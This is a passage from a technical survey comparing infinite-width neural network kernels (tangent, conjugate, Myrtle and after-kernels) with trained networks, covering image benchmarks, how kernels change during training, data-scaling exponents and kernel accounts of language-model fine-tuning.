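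Shifting a photograph so far that half of it wraps around to the opposite edge produces an unrealistic image, and training on such images can reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues therefore limited the shifts to $c$ pixels in each direction, which takes no extra computation once the full table exists. For the tangent kernel with five convolutional layers, accuracy was 66.55% with no shifts, 76.79% with all shifts, and 80.11% with $c = 12$. On Fashion-MNIST, whose garments are already centred, the best limit was four pixels. The best conjugate kernel reached 80.78% on CIFAR-10, or 82.20% with mirror images added to the training set.

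They then added an older technique from Coates and colleagues, which uses 2,048 random 5-by-5-pixel patches from the training images as the filters of an extra first layer. The kernel still counts as fixed because the patches are chosen without using the labels. With this layer and mirror images of the training data, the conjugate kernel reached 88.92%, about the accuracy of the 2012 network AlexNet. The patch technique on its own, with 256,000 patches, gets 85.6%.

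### Preprocessing and better architectures

Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, looked for an architecture that would work well both as a network and as a kernel. They simplified a fast network by David Page until only 3 by 3 convolutions, 2 by 2 average pooling and ReLUs remained, with the pooling done in stages between the convolutions instead of all at the end. They then computed the conjugate kernels, known as the Myrtle kernels, of versions with 5, 7 and 10 layers.

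| Version | Kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, no whitening | 77.7% | 87.8% |
| 5 layers | 85.8% | 89.8% |
| 10 layers | 87.5% | 91.2% |
| 10 layers, mirror images | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| 10 layers, mirror images, crops and cut-outs | – | 96.0% |

Whitening is a linear transformation that removes the correlations between pixels while changing each image as little as possible. It raised the kernel's accuracy by eight points and the network's by two. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels in raw photographs are nearly equal, so broad patches of brightness dominate the kernel and edges have little effect on it. A network can learn to give edges more weight, but with a fixed kernel this has to be done in advance.

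The kernel that reached 89.8% replaces the dual activation of the ReLU with a Gaussian one, so it no longer corresponds exactly to the ReLU network beside it. Shankar and colleagues also chose a constant in the final prediction step to maximize accuracy on the test set, which added about 0.3 points. They checked their methods on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 additional and harder test images. There the kernel got 78.3% and the network with mirror images got 84.8%, so the network led by 6.5 points, compared with 3.6 on the original test set.

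The last row has no kernel result because computing one would take too long. A network can train on a newly altered image at every step with almost no extra computation. Kernel regression must treat each altered copy as another training example, so using a hundred copies per image makes the kernel matrix 10,000 times larger, and solving the equations may take a million times longer.

Some of these comparisons depend heavily on which network is used. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, the kernel and the plain network had similar accuracy, at 65.3% and 64.7%. With mirror images, the kernel got 68.2% and the network 71.4%, and batch normalization raised the network to 74.7%. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, the plain network did far worse than the kernels, but it beat them after Shankar and colleagues added batch normalization. They suspect that the plain network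 had trouble training in both cases.

### What helps networks and what helps kernels

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) is the most systematic comparison. For three architectures, the researchers changed one aspect of training at a time and computed the matching kernels with *Neural Tangents* (2019), a software library that derives infinite-width kernels from a description of a network. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. They trained all three on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and set aside 5,000 for tuning.

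| Architecture | Tangent kernel | Conjugate kernel | Plain network | Best conjugate kernel | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.3% | 58.6% | 47.8% | 62.4% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 66.8% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 73.2% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 77.0% | 78.0% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

The plain networks were trained with a small learning rate and no additional techniques, the setting closest to the theory. Two of the three performed worse than their corresponding kernels. The best kernels used whitening and augmentation, and the best networks used augmentation, weight decay, a large learning rate and early stopping.

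Several of these ingredients take a network out of the kernel regime. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, whereas the ridge penalty of the tangent kernel in effect pulls them toward their starting values. A learning rate above the critical one would make the linearized network diverge, so a network that trains stably at that rate can't be behaving like its linearization. For the convolutional network without pooling, weight decay and early stopping together raised accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%, nine points above the tangent kernel. With augmentation as well, this network came within about a point of the pooled one, apparently because it learned from the data that position doesn't matter much. Its kernel stayed at 73.2%, which is consistent with shared filters having no effect in an infinitely wide network without pooling.

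Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of 64 networks to see how much of a network's error comes from its random starting weights. For the fully connected architecture, the average reached 58.1% accuracy, almost the same as the kernel, so single networks had been less accurate mainly because their predictions varied with the starting weights. With pooling, the averaged networks reached about 85%, well above the 77% or 78% of the kernel without data augmentation. Augmentation raised the kernel to about the same level.

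In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that fits this pattern. They study networks with random weights conditioned on the data, at widths comparable to the number of examples. For a fully connected network with one hidden layer and one output, finite width only multiplies the conjugate kernel by a number that depends on the data. With $\lambda = 0$, this factor cancels in the regression formula, so the average prediction stays the same and only the spread changes. In a convolutional network, finite width transforms the kernel locally in a more complicated way, which can also change the average prediction. The theory is approximate, and its tests used about a thousand training examples.

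In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the conjugate kernel usually did a little better than the tangent kernel, although it corresponds to training only the last layer. Its lead was a point or less in most settings, and 2.7 points for the unpooled convolutional kernel with augmentation. They stress that the comparison is only accurate if the ridge penalty $\lambda$ is tuned separately for each kernel. The conjugate kernel also takes about half the memory and computation. But on Fashion-MNIST, Li and colleagues got 94.07% with the tangent kernel and 93.79% with the conjugate kernel, and on CIFAR-10 the tangent kernel was better in their shallow networks without pooling. At least on these images, the kernel in Daniely's theorem is generally no weaker than the one in the equivalence theorems.

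Kernel regression also has a numerical problem that SGD does not. The pooled kernels have some extremely small eigenvalues, and with more than about 10,000 images, the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic exceed them. Lee and colleagues used 64-bit numbers, which took about 1,200 GPU hours for each pooled kernel. Li and colleagues had used 32-bit numbers and a ridge penalty about as large as the rounding errors. The two groups' accuracies for the plain pooled kernels still agree to within a percentage point.

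### Kernels with millions of images

Until 2023, nobody had fitted a convolutional kernel to nearly as much augmented data as a network gets. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the computation over many GPUs and solved the regression equations with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that uses $G$ only to multiply vectors. Their largest matrix, for five million images, took up about 100 terabytes.

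A ten-layer Myrtle kernel reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 altered copies of each training image, a million images in all. This was the highest accuracy published for a fixed kernel at the time. A network of the same architecture, with its own augmentation, had reached 96.0% three years earlier, so the kernel made more than twice as many errors. On CIFAR-10.1, the kernel reached 79.4% and the network 89.8%.

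Adlam and colleagues also trained kernels on CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. On the real CIFAR-10 test images, the fully connected kernel's accuracy rose from 62.4% with augmented CIFAR-10 data in Lee and colleagues' study to 69.9% with two million synthetic images. The accuracy of the convolutional kernel without pooling rose from 73.2% to 83.4% with five million. These results come closest to showing what the kernel spaces contain. The spaces include much better functions than regression finds from the 50,000 standard training images, and the error was still falling as a power of the number of images.

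A universal kernel can approximate even the best network, so the best function in the kernel's whole space is not a useful benchmark. It is more useful to compare how many images each method needs to find a good function, and networks need far fewer. The unpooled network in Lee and colleagues' study reached 85.6% accuracy from 45,000 real images and altered copies of them, two points more than its kernel reached from five million synthetic images. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the kernel, because the synthetic images differ somewhat from the real ones.

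Tiny ImageNet is a harder test, with 200 classes and 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels. The Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% accuracy on it. For networks trained without augmentation, Adlam and colleagues cite 43.1% for an 18-layer residual network and 45.4% for ConvMixer, a newer design. The kernel is competitive in this setting, but practitioners rarely train image networks without augmentation.

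The full ImageNet has 1.2 million images, fewer than the largest set Adlam and colleagues used, but networks usually take them at 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, each pair of images takes 2,401 times as much computation as a CIFAR-10 pair. Based on their figure of about 300 GPU hours for CIFAR-10, computing the ImageNet kernel matrix would take nearly 300 million GPU hours on the same hardware.

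Kernels do better where network designers have had less time to tune their architectures. Adlam and colleagues used kernels to predict how mutations affect a virus protein used in gene therapy, and beat the best published results on three of six versions of the task. On a benchmark of the biological activity of small molecules, their graph kernel had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two standard graph networks and 0.301 for the best specialized method.

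### Kernels that learn from the labels

Since 2023, accuracy gains have come from kernels that adapt to the task. In a deep kernel machine, each layer has a table of similarities, as in the conjugate kernel, but training adjusts the tables to fit the labels. The method also needs much less computation because it uses a limited number of representative points instead of the whole training set.

*Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023) reports 92.7% on CIFAR-10, using about a tenth of the computation of the Myrtle kernels. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (2024) reports 94.52%. A network with the same architecture got 94.55% when trained with Adam and 95.36% with SGD. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* computes label-dependent kernels for two-layer convolutional networks from infinite-width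 limits in which the networks learn features.

These results narrow the gap between kernels and networks to less than a percentage point, but not for the kernels in Daniely's theorem or the equivalence theorems, which are fixed before training. The fixed-kernel record still seems to be 91.2%, whereas Google's vision transformers passed 99% on CIFAR-10 in 2020 after pretraining on about 300 million other photographs. By Yang and Hu's theorem, a network in the kernel regime cannot benefit from such pretraining.

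## How the tangent kernel of a real network changes in training

Convolutional networks trained on photographs usually do better than their infinite-width kernels, which suggests that their tangent kernels change during training. Researchers can measure this change directly by computing a finite network's gradients at different times.

### Measuring the kernel of a finite network

The empirical tangent kernel is the tangent kernel of an actual network with its current weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes it in terms of a matrix $J_t$ with one row per training input, which holds the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights at time $t$:

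$$H(t) = J_t J_t^\top .$$

If $H(t)$ has no zero eigenvalue, some small change in the weights can correct any error on the training set. The equation $du/dt = -H(t)(u-y)$ for the training outputs predicts training only if we also know how $H(t)$ will change. Zhang and colleagues point out that two networks can have the same outputs and tangent kernel at one moment but different kernels later, because the kernel's change depends on higher derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

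With ten network outputs and 50,000 images, $H(t)$ has 500,000 rows, one for each output on each image. Researchers therefore compute it on a few hundred images, or train the linearized network with SGD, which solves the same regression problem without computing the matrix.

To track the kernel, researchers pause training and compare the current matrix with an earlier one. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, use the distance

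$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H H'^\top)}{\|H\|\,\|H'\|},$$

where $\|H\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Doubling every entry of a kernel gives a distance of zero, so the measure ignores mere changes of scale. In the earlier example of two inputs with correlation 0.5, the initial matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 off it. If training changed the off-diagonal entries to −0.942, so that the network treated the two inputs as opposites, the distance would be 0.36.

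A kernel can also change a lot without becoming more useful, so researchers test how well it predicts. One test linearizes the network at its current weights and continues training the linearized version, which starts from the function the network has already learned. A stricter test discards that function and fits the labels using only the gradients of the network's output at its current weights as features.

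### Standard networks in the lazy regime

Chizat and colleagues tested whether standard convolutional networks still classify CIFAR-10 images well when training is lazy. They took VGG-11, a plain network with 11 layers of weights, subtracted its initial output, and multiplied the result by a factor $\alpha$ between 1 and $10^7$. Test accuracy fell sharply as $\alpha$ grew and then levelled off. To check that training was lazy, they counted how many ReLU neurons were on for the same test images before and after training.

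They then widened VGG-11 eightfold and an 18-layer residual network (ResNet) sevenfold, hoping to improve the lazy versions. With $\alpha = 10^7$, essentially no neuron switched between on and off. The wide VGG-11 reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 89.7% when trained normally, and the ResNet reached 56.7%, compared with 91.0%. Other methods with fixed features reached 82% to 84%.

The lazy networks fit only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images, although they had more than enough weights to fit all of them. The cause is poor conditioning, meaning the kernel's eigenvalues differ greatly in size. Chizat and colleagues computed the tangent kernel of VGG-11 on 500 images, which gives 5,000 eigenvalues for the ten outputs. The largest ten or so were about ten times larger than the rest, which fell roughly in proportion to one over their rank. If that pattern holds to the end of the list,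 the slowest component of the error takes more than 4,000 times as long to shrink as the fastest. Images of random pixels gave a similar pattern, so the problem seems to come from the architecture.

The 61.7% therefore measures how far the linearized network got before training stopped, and the best function in its kernel space may be much better. Chizat and colleagues didn't solve the regression exactly, so nobody knows how much of the 28-point gap is due to poor conditioning. Arora and colleagues did solve it exactly for an infinitely wide network with pooling, and the kernel's accuracy was within six points of the network's. But poor conditioning can't explain the whole gap, because the normal network started with the same kind of kernel and still fit 99.9% of its training images. Its kernel must have changed in a way that made the labels easier to fit.

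Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020), in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, linearized two older convolutional networks without rescaling their outputs. LeNet has about 60,000 weights and AlexNet about 60 million. For AlexNet they used 13,000 ImageNet photographs of ten kinds of snake, a deliberately hard task. In this table, a factor such as ×60 means that every layer is that many times wider than usual:

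| Network | Data | Trained normally | Linearized | Linearized, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% | 92.9% |
| LeNet ×60 | MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% | – |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% | 42.9% |
| LeNet ×60 | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% | – |
| AlexNet | Snakes | 53.8% | 35.2% | 54.7% |
| AlexNet ×4 | Snakes | 57.0% | 39.2% | – |

On MNIST, the linearized LeNet of normal width did about as well as logistic regression on the raw pixels, so its gradient features were almost useless. It has too few weights to fit arbitrary labels, since 50,000 images with ten outputs each give 500,000 equations. The wider versions have enough weights, but their features are still nearly redundant. On 600 images, the effective number of independent features rose with width but stayed far below the number of equations, 6,000.

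Widening LeNet almost closed the gap on MNIST and reduced it from 20 to 13 points on CIFAR-10. Samarin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that feature learning matters more on harder data. For AlexNet the gap hardly changed, but each accuracy has a sampling error of about two points because the snake test set has only 500 images.

Samarin and colleagues also tracked the output for individual MNIST digits during training. The outputs of LeNet and its linearized version diverged immediately at normal width but stayed closer together at larger widths. In 2019, Lee, Xiao and colleagues had found that a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 followed its linearized version well. Samarin and colleagues note that this network had only reached somewhat below 80% training accuracy, and that a gap in test accuracy between the two seemed to be opening towards the end.

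### How quickly the kernel changes

Fort and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. Its tangent kernel changed very quickly during the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slow, constant speed. The pattern was the same with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown was not just an effect of lowering the learning rate during training.

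The early epochs also determined which region of low loss the network reached. Fort and colleagues copied the network at various moments and trained pairs of copies on different random batches. If they made the copies in the first two or three epochs, the pair ended in separate regions, and the error rose along the straight line between their weights. Copies made later ended in the same region. The kernel began to change more slowly at about the time when copies started ending in the same region.

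To find out when the kernel becomes useful, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally for some number of epochs and then continued with its linearized version. After three or four epochs of normal training, the final error was at most a third of the error with the initial kernel. After 30 to 90 epochs, it matched the error of a network trained normally for all 200. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the linearized network starts from a function that is already good and they stopped its training at its best test error.

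Large learning rates explain only some of the difference between normal and linearized training. When Fort and colleagues switched from normal training in the first few epochs, ordinary training at a very small learning rate still beat linearized training. Theories that keep the kernel constant therefore fail early in training, when the kernel changes most, even if the steps are small.

How much the kernel changes also depends on the optimizer. Wang, Engel and colleagues, in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained the same network of 1,500 hidden neurons on 2,000 artificial examples in 1,000 dimensions. The labels depended mainly on one direction of the input. The results differed widely:

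| Training | Test error | Eigenvalues of the kernels after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.364 | Unchanged |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged |
| Regression with the initial tangent kernel | 0.319 | – |
| SGD, learning rate 22 | 0.238 | One large new eigenvalue |
| Adam | 0.211 | Several large eigenvalues and a long tail |

The eigenvalues of the conjugate and tangent kernels behaved in the same way. With small steps, the network did worse than regression with its initial kernel. With large steps, a new eigenvalue appeared, and its eigenvector aligned with the direction that determined the labels. Wang and colleagues also proved that, for networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of examples, the overall eigenvalue distribution stays the same under gradient descent with a limited learning rate. Their theorem allows a few outliers, and the experiments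 showed learning in those outliers.

Later measurements on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, resemble those of Fort and colleagues. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel on ten training examples for 800 epochs. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs and looked practically fixed from epoch 219 on. But ten examples are a small sample, and a kernel that looks fixed can still be improving.

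### How the error falls with more data

For many networks, the test error falls as a power of the number of training examples $n$,

$$\text{error} \approx C\,n^{-\beta}.$$

The data-scaling exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly performance improves with more data, and $C$ sets the overall level. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured both for networks and their kernels, mainly on the task of telling dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10. They favoured the kernels by using the NTK parametrization, the squared loss, and learning rates low enough for the linearized network to converge. Under these conditions, all three methods they compared become identical at infinite width.

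| Method | Exponent $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Kernel of the finite network at initialization | 0.185 |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 |
| Network with 64 channels | 0.307 |
| Network with 16 channels | 0.276 |
| Network with 1,024 channels | 0.279 |
| Network, learning rate three times higher | 0.333 |
| Network, learning rate ten times lower | 0.262 |
| Network, full-batch gradient descent | 0.294 |

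The network's exponent was higher than the kernels' in every case. To halve its error, the 64-channel network needs about 10 times as many examples, the infinite-width kernel about 26 times as many, and the initial finite kernel about 42 times as many.

A difference in exponents matters more than a fixed gap in accuracy because its effect grows with the amount of data. Suppose a kernel makes 20% more errors than a network, but both have an exponent of 0.307. The kernel needs 1.8 times as many examples to match the network, whatever the size of the training set, and a theory of the kernel would explain how the network improves with data. If the two instead have the same error at 1,000 examples, but the kernel's exponent is 0.213 and the network's is 0.307, the kernel's error at a million examples is 1.9 times the network's. The kernel would need about 21 million examples to match it.

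Accuracy at a single training set size can also mislead, because whether the network or its kernel does better may depend on the amount of data or the training settings. In Lee and colleagues' 2020 comparison, plain fully connected networks were less accurate than their kernels, but well-tuned ones were more accurate. Vyas and colleagues consider exponents more robust to such choices. An exponent is still a fit over a limited range, and this one comes from a two-class task with synthetic images. A similar experiment, which classified digits in photographs of house numbers as odd or even, supported the same conclusions.

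These results also show that extra width helps only up to a point. Vyas and colleagues widened a network while keeping the number of training examples at 4,000. The performance of its initial kernel rose steadily towards that of the infinite-width kernel, while the performance of the network itself rose at first and then fell towards the same level from above. The width of a realistic network is usually much smaller than the number of training examples, whereas the equivalence theorems need it to be much larger.

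Kernels taken later in training also failed to match the network's exponent. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on 16,000 and 64,000 examples, extracted the final kernels, and measured how quickly regression with each kernel improved with more data. The exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, lower than for the initial kernel, although the kernel from 64,000 examples predicted better than the one from 16,000. The exponents are probably low because these kernels already contain much of the information in the labels, so they do well with few examples and gain little from more. To match the network's learning curve, the kernel has to keep changing as the training set grows. When the final regression used 500 examples, kernels kept improving as the networks they came from were trained on more data, up to about a million examples.

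Vyas and colleagues measured the kernel over time, and their results seem to contradict those of Fort and colleagues. In a run with 64,000 examples, they extracted the kernel at many points and plotted its test error against time on log-log axes. The kernel hardly changed for the first 140 batches, about half an epoch. Its error then fell along a nearly straight line, with no slower phase, until the network had fit more than 95% of the training data, 32 epochs in.

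Much of the disagreement comes from the scale of the axes. If the error halves whenever training time quadruples, an error of 10% at epoch 1 falls to 5% at epoch 4 and 2.5% at epoch 16. This looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one on linear axes, but it is a straight line on a log-log plot. Both groups agree that most of the absolute improvement comes early and that the kernel continues to improve afterwards. A theory meant to explain how error depends on the amount of data therefore can't treat the kernel as fixed after the first few epochs.

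### The kernel after training

The after-kernel is the empirical tangent kernel at the end of training. Vyas and colleagues fit it to the network's training examples, starting from zero and without the network's output, and got nearly the same test error as the network at every training set size. So the change in the kernel accounts for the network's advantage over its initial kernel.

This makes it tempting to apply the theory of kernel regression to trained networks after all. But the after-kernel depends on the labels, so the classical bound does not cover it. For ReLU networks without biases, the after-kernel is even certain to contain the network's own function. Multiplying all $q$ layers of weights by $\lambda$ multiplies the output of such a network by $\lambda^q$, and taking the derivative at $\lambda = 1$ gives

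$$\langle \nabla_w f(x),\, w\rangle = q\,f(x),$$

so $f$ is linear in its own gradient features, with kernel norm at most $\|w\|/q$. This holds for a network that has learned to recognize cats and equally for one that has memorized random labels. The agreement between a network and its after-kernel therefore gives no reason to expect good predictions.

Fresh examples partly solve the problem. The after-kernel doesn't depend on examples the network hasn't seen, so the classical bound applies to regression on those. Vyas and colleagues found similar errors when they fit the after-kernel to fresh examples. But the bound covers only this second round of learning. A guarantee for SGD would also need to cover whether the first round produces a good kernel and how many examples that takes. These questions remain open except in a few cases, including staircase functions and the other special targets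 discussed earlier.

Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*, drop the network's output entirely and train its tangent kernel. They adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize an estimate of the error that kernel regression would make on new data. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by $n$, and let $z$ be the ridge penalty. The estimate is equivalent to

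$$\frac{\text{training error}}{(1 - D/n)^2}, \qquad D = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z},$$

where $D$ is roughly the number of independent directions that the regression uses to fit the labels. A training error of 0.01 with $D = 800$ and $n = 1{,}000$ gives an estimated test error of 0.25. The kernel can't get a good score just by memorizing, because memorizing uses up directions.

On 121 small classification datasets, the average accuracies were:

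| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly trained tangent kernel | 85.45% |
| Recursive feature machine, another kernel that learns from labels | 85.37% |
| After-kernel of a trained network | 85.13% |
| Laplace kernel | 83.76% |
| Fixed tangent kernel | 82.70% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The after-kernel beat the network by almost six points, so it may be a better predictor than the network it comes from on small datasets. The comparison somewhat favours the first and third methods, because Schwab and colleagues report the highest held-out accuracy of those methods over many settings, while most of the other results come from an earlier benchmark. Training the kernel directly also gave the lowest errors in further tests on MNIST digits and particle physics data, with 1,000 examples each.

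As with other kernels, regression with directly trained kernels gets slow on large datasets, and Schwab and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees for future work. The error estimate can be accurate for a single fixed kernel but too optimistic for the best of many, because the optimizer selects kernels that score well on the particular labels in the dataset.

### Fine-tuning, where weights move little

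Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network on a new and usually small set of examples. The weights start near a good solution, so they may not need to move far, and the pretrained network's tangent kernel may describe fine-tuning well. The main objection to the after-kernel doesn't apply here. The pretrained kernel depends on the pretraining data, but it is fixed before anyone looks at the new task's labels, so classical kernel bounds apply to the regression.

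Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words. They used 14 text classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. In most experiments, they added a prompt that turned the task into a missing-word problem. To classify a film review, for example, they added "It was" and a gap, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

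By their definition, fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if the network stays close to its linearized version and its gradients hardly change. They prove that this happens in the limit of infinite width, provided that the pretrained model's error on the prompted task, before any fine-tuning, shrinks to zero as width grows. The updates needed to correct that error then vanish too. A second paper, *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026), proves that the kernel stays stable when training starts from pretrained weights, if the network is wide enough.

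In the experiments, kernel regression did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on eight. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per class:

| Task | Fine-tuning with SGD | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
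| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues blame unnatural prompts for the failures. For TREC the prompt was just a colon, which gave no information about the task. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by three points with prompts, it trailed by up to 16 without them. Their criteria for kernel behaviour are generous, though. A linearized network passes if it achieves half of fine-tuning's improvement, a threshold they chose by hand. On news topics the kernel worked, but fine-tuning with Adam didn't show kernel behaviour, perhaps because the best learning rate was too large.

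The kernel view may also explain why LoRA works, even though it trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the pretrained weight matrices fixed and trains only a small correction to each, the product of two narrow matrices. At the start of fine-tuning, its gradients are a random projection of the full gradients. Random projections nearly preserve inner products, so the kernel is almost the same as for full fine-tuning. This explanation applies only to tasks where fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour.

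Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, don't assume that fine-tuning is lazy but try to make it so. They add the same kind of penalty on the distance from the starting weights that Plenk and colleagues used for classifiers, and fine-tune RoBERTa-base with LoRA. On two tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and classifying film reviews (SST-2), they compared the network with its linearized version at one point in training:

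| Task | Penalty strength | Distance moved by the weights | Gap between outputs and linearized outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 kept the weights much closer to their starting point with almost no loss of accuracy, so good solutions exist near the pretrained weights. The evidence that the penalty makes fine-tuning linear is weaker. On CoLA the weights moved 64% less, but the gap to the linearized outputs shrank by only 24%. On SST-2 a mild penalty even widened the gap. The accuracies were also measured on the fine-tuned network, not its linearized version, so we can't tell from them how well the kernel would have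 done. The theoretical bound on the gap also grows with training time and doesn't go to zero however strong the penalty is.

The same paper uses the kernel to predict which tasks will be easy to fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest on 32 examples. Across four datasets, a lower ratio went with lower training loss and higher accuracy. But when they changed which layers to train, the ratio often failed to predict accuracy. They attribute this to a constant they hadn't adjusted.

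RoBERTa-base has 125 million weights, far fewer than the language models people use in 2026, and the tasks are short classification problems. It is unclear whether kernels describe longer fine-tuning, in which a model has to learn new skills. Even where kernels do describe fine-tuning, the description depends on a pretrained network whose gradients are already useful. Yang and Hu's theorem implies that pretraining in the kernel regime could not have produced such gradients, so the kernel account of fine-tuning does not explain how the network learned its features.
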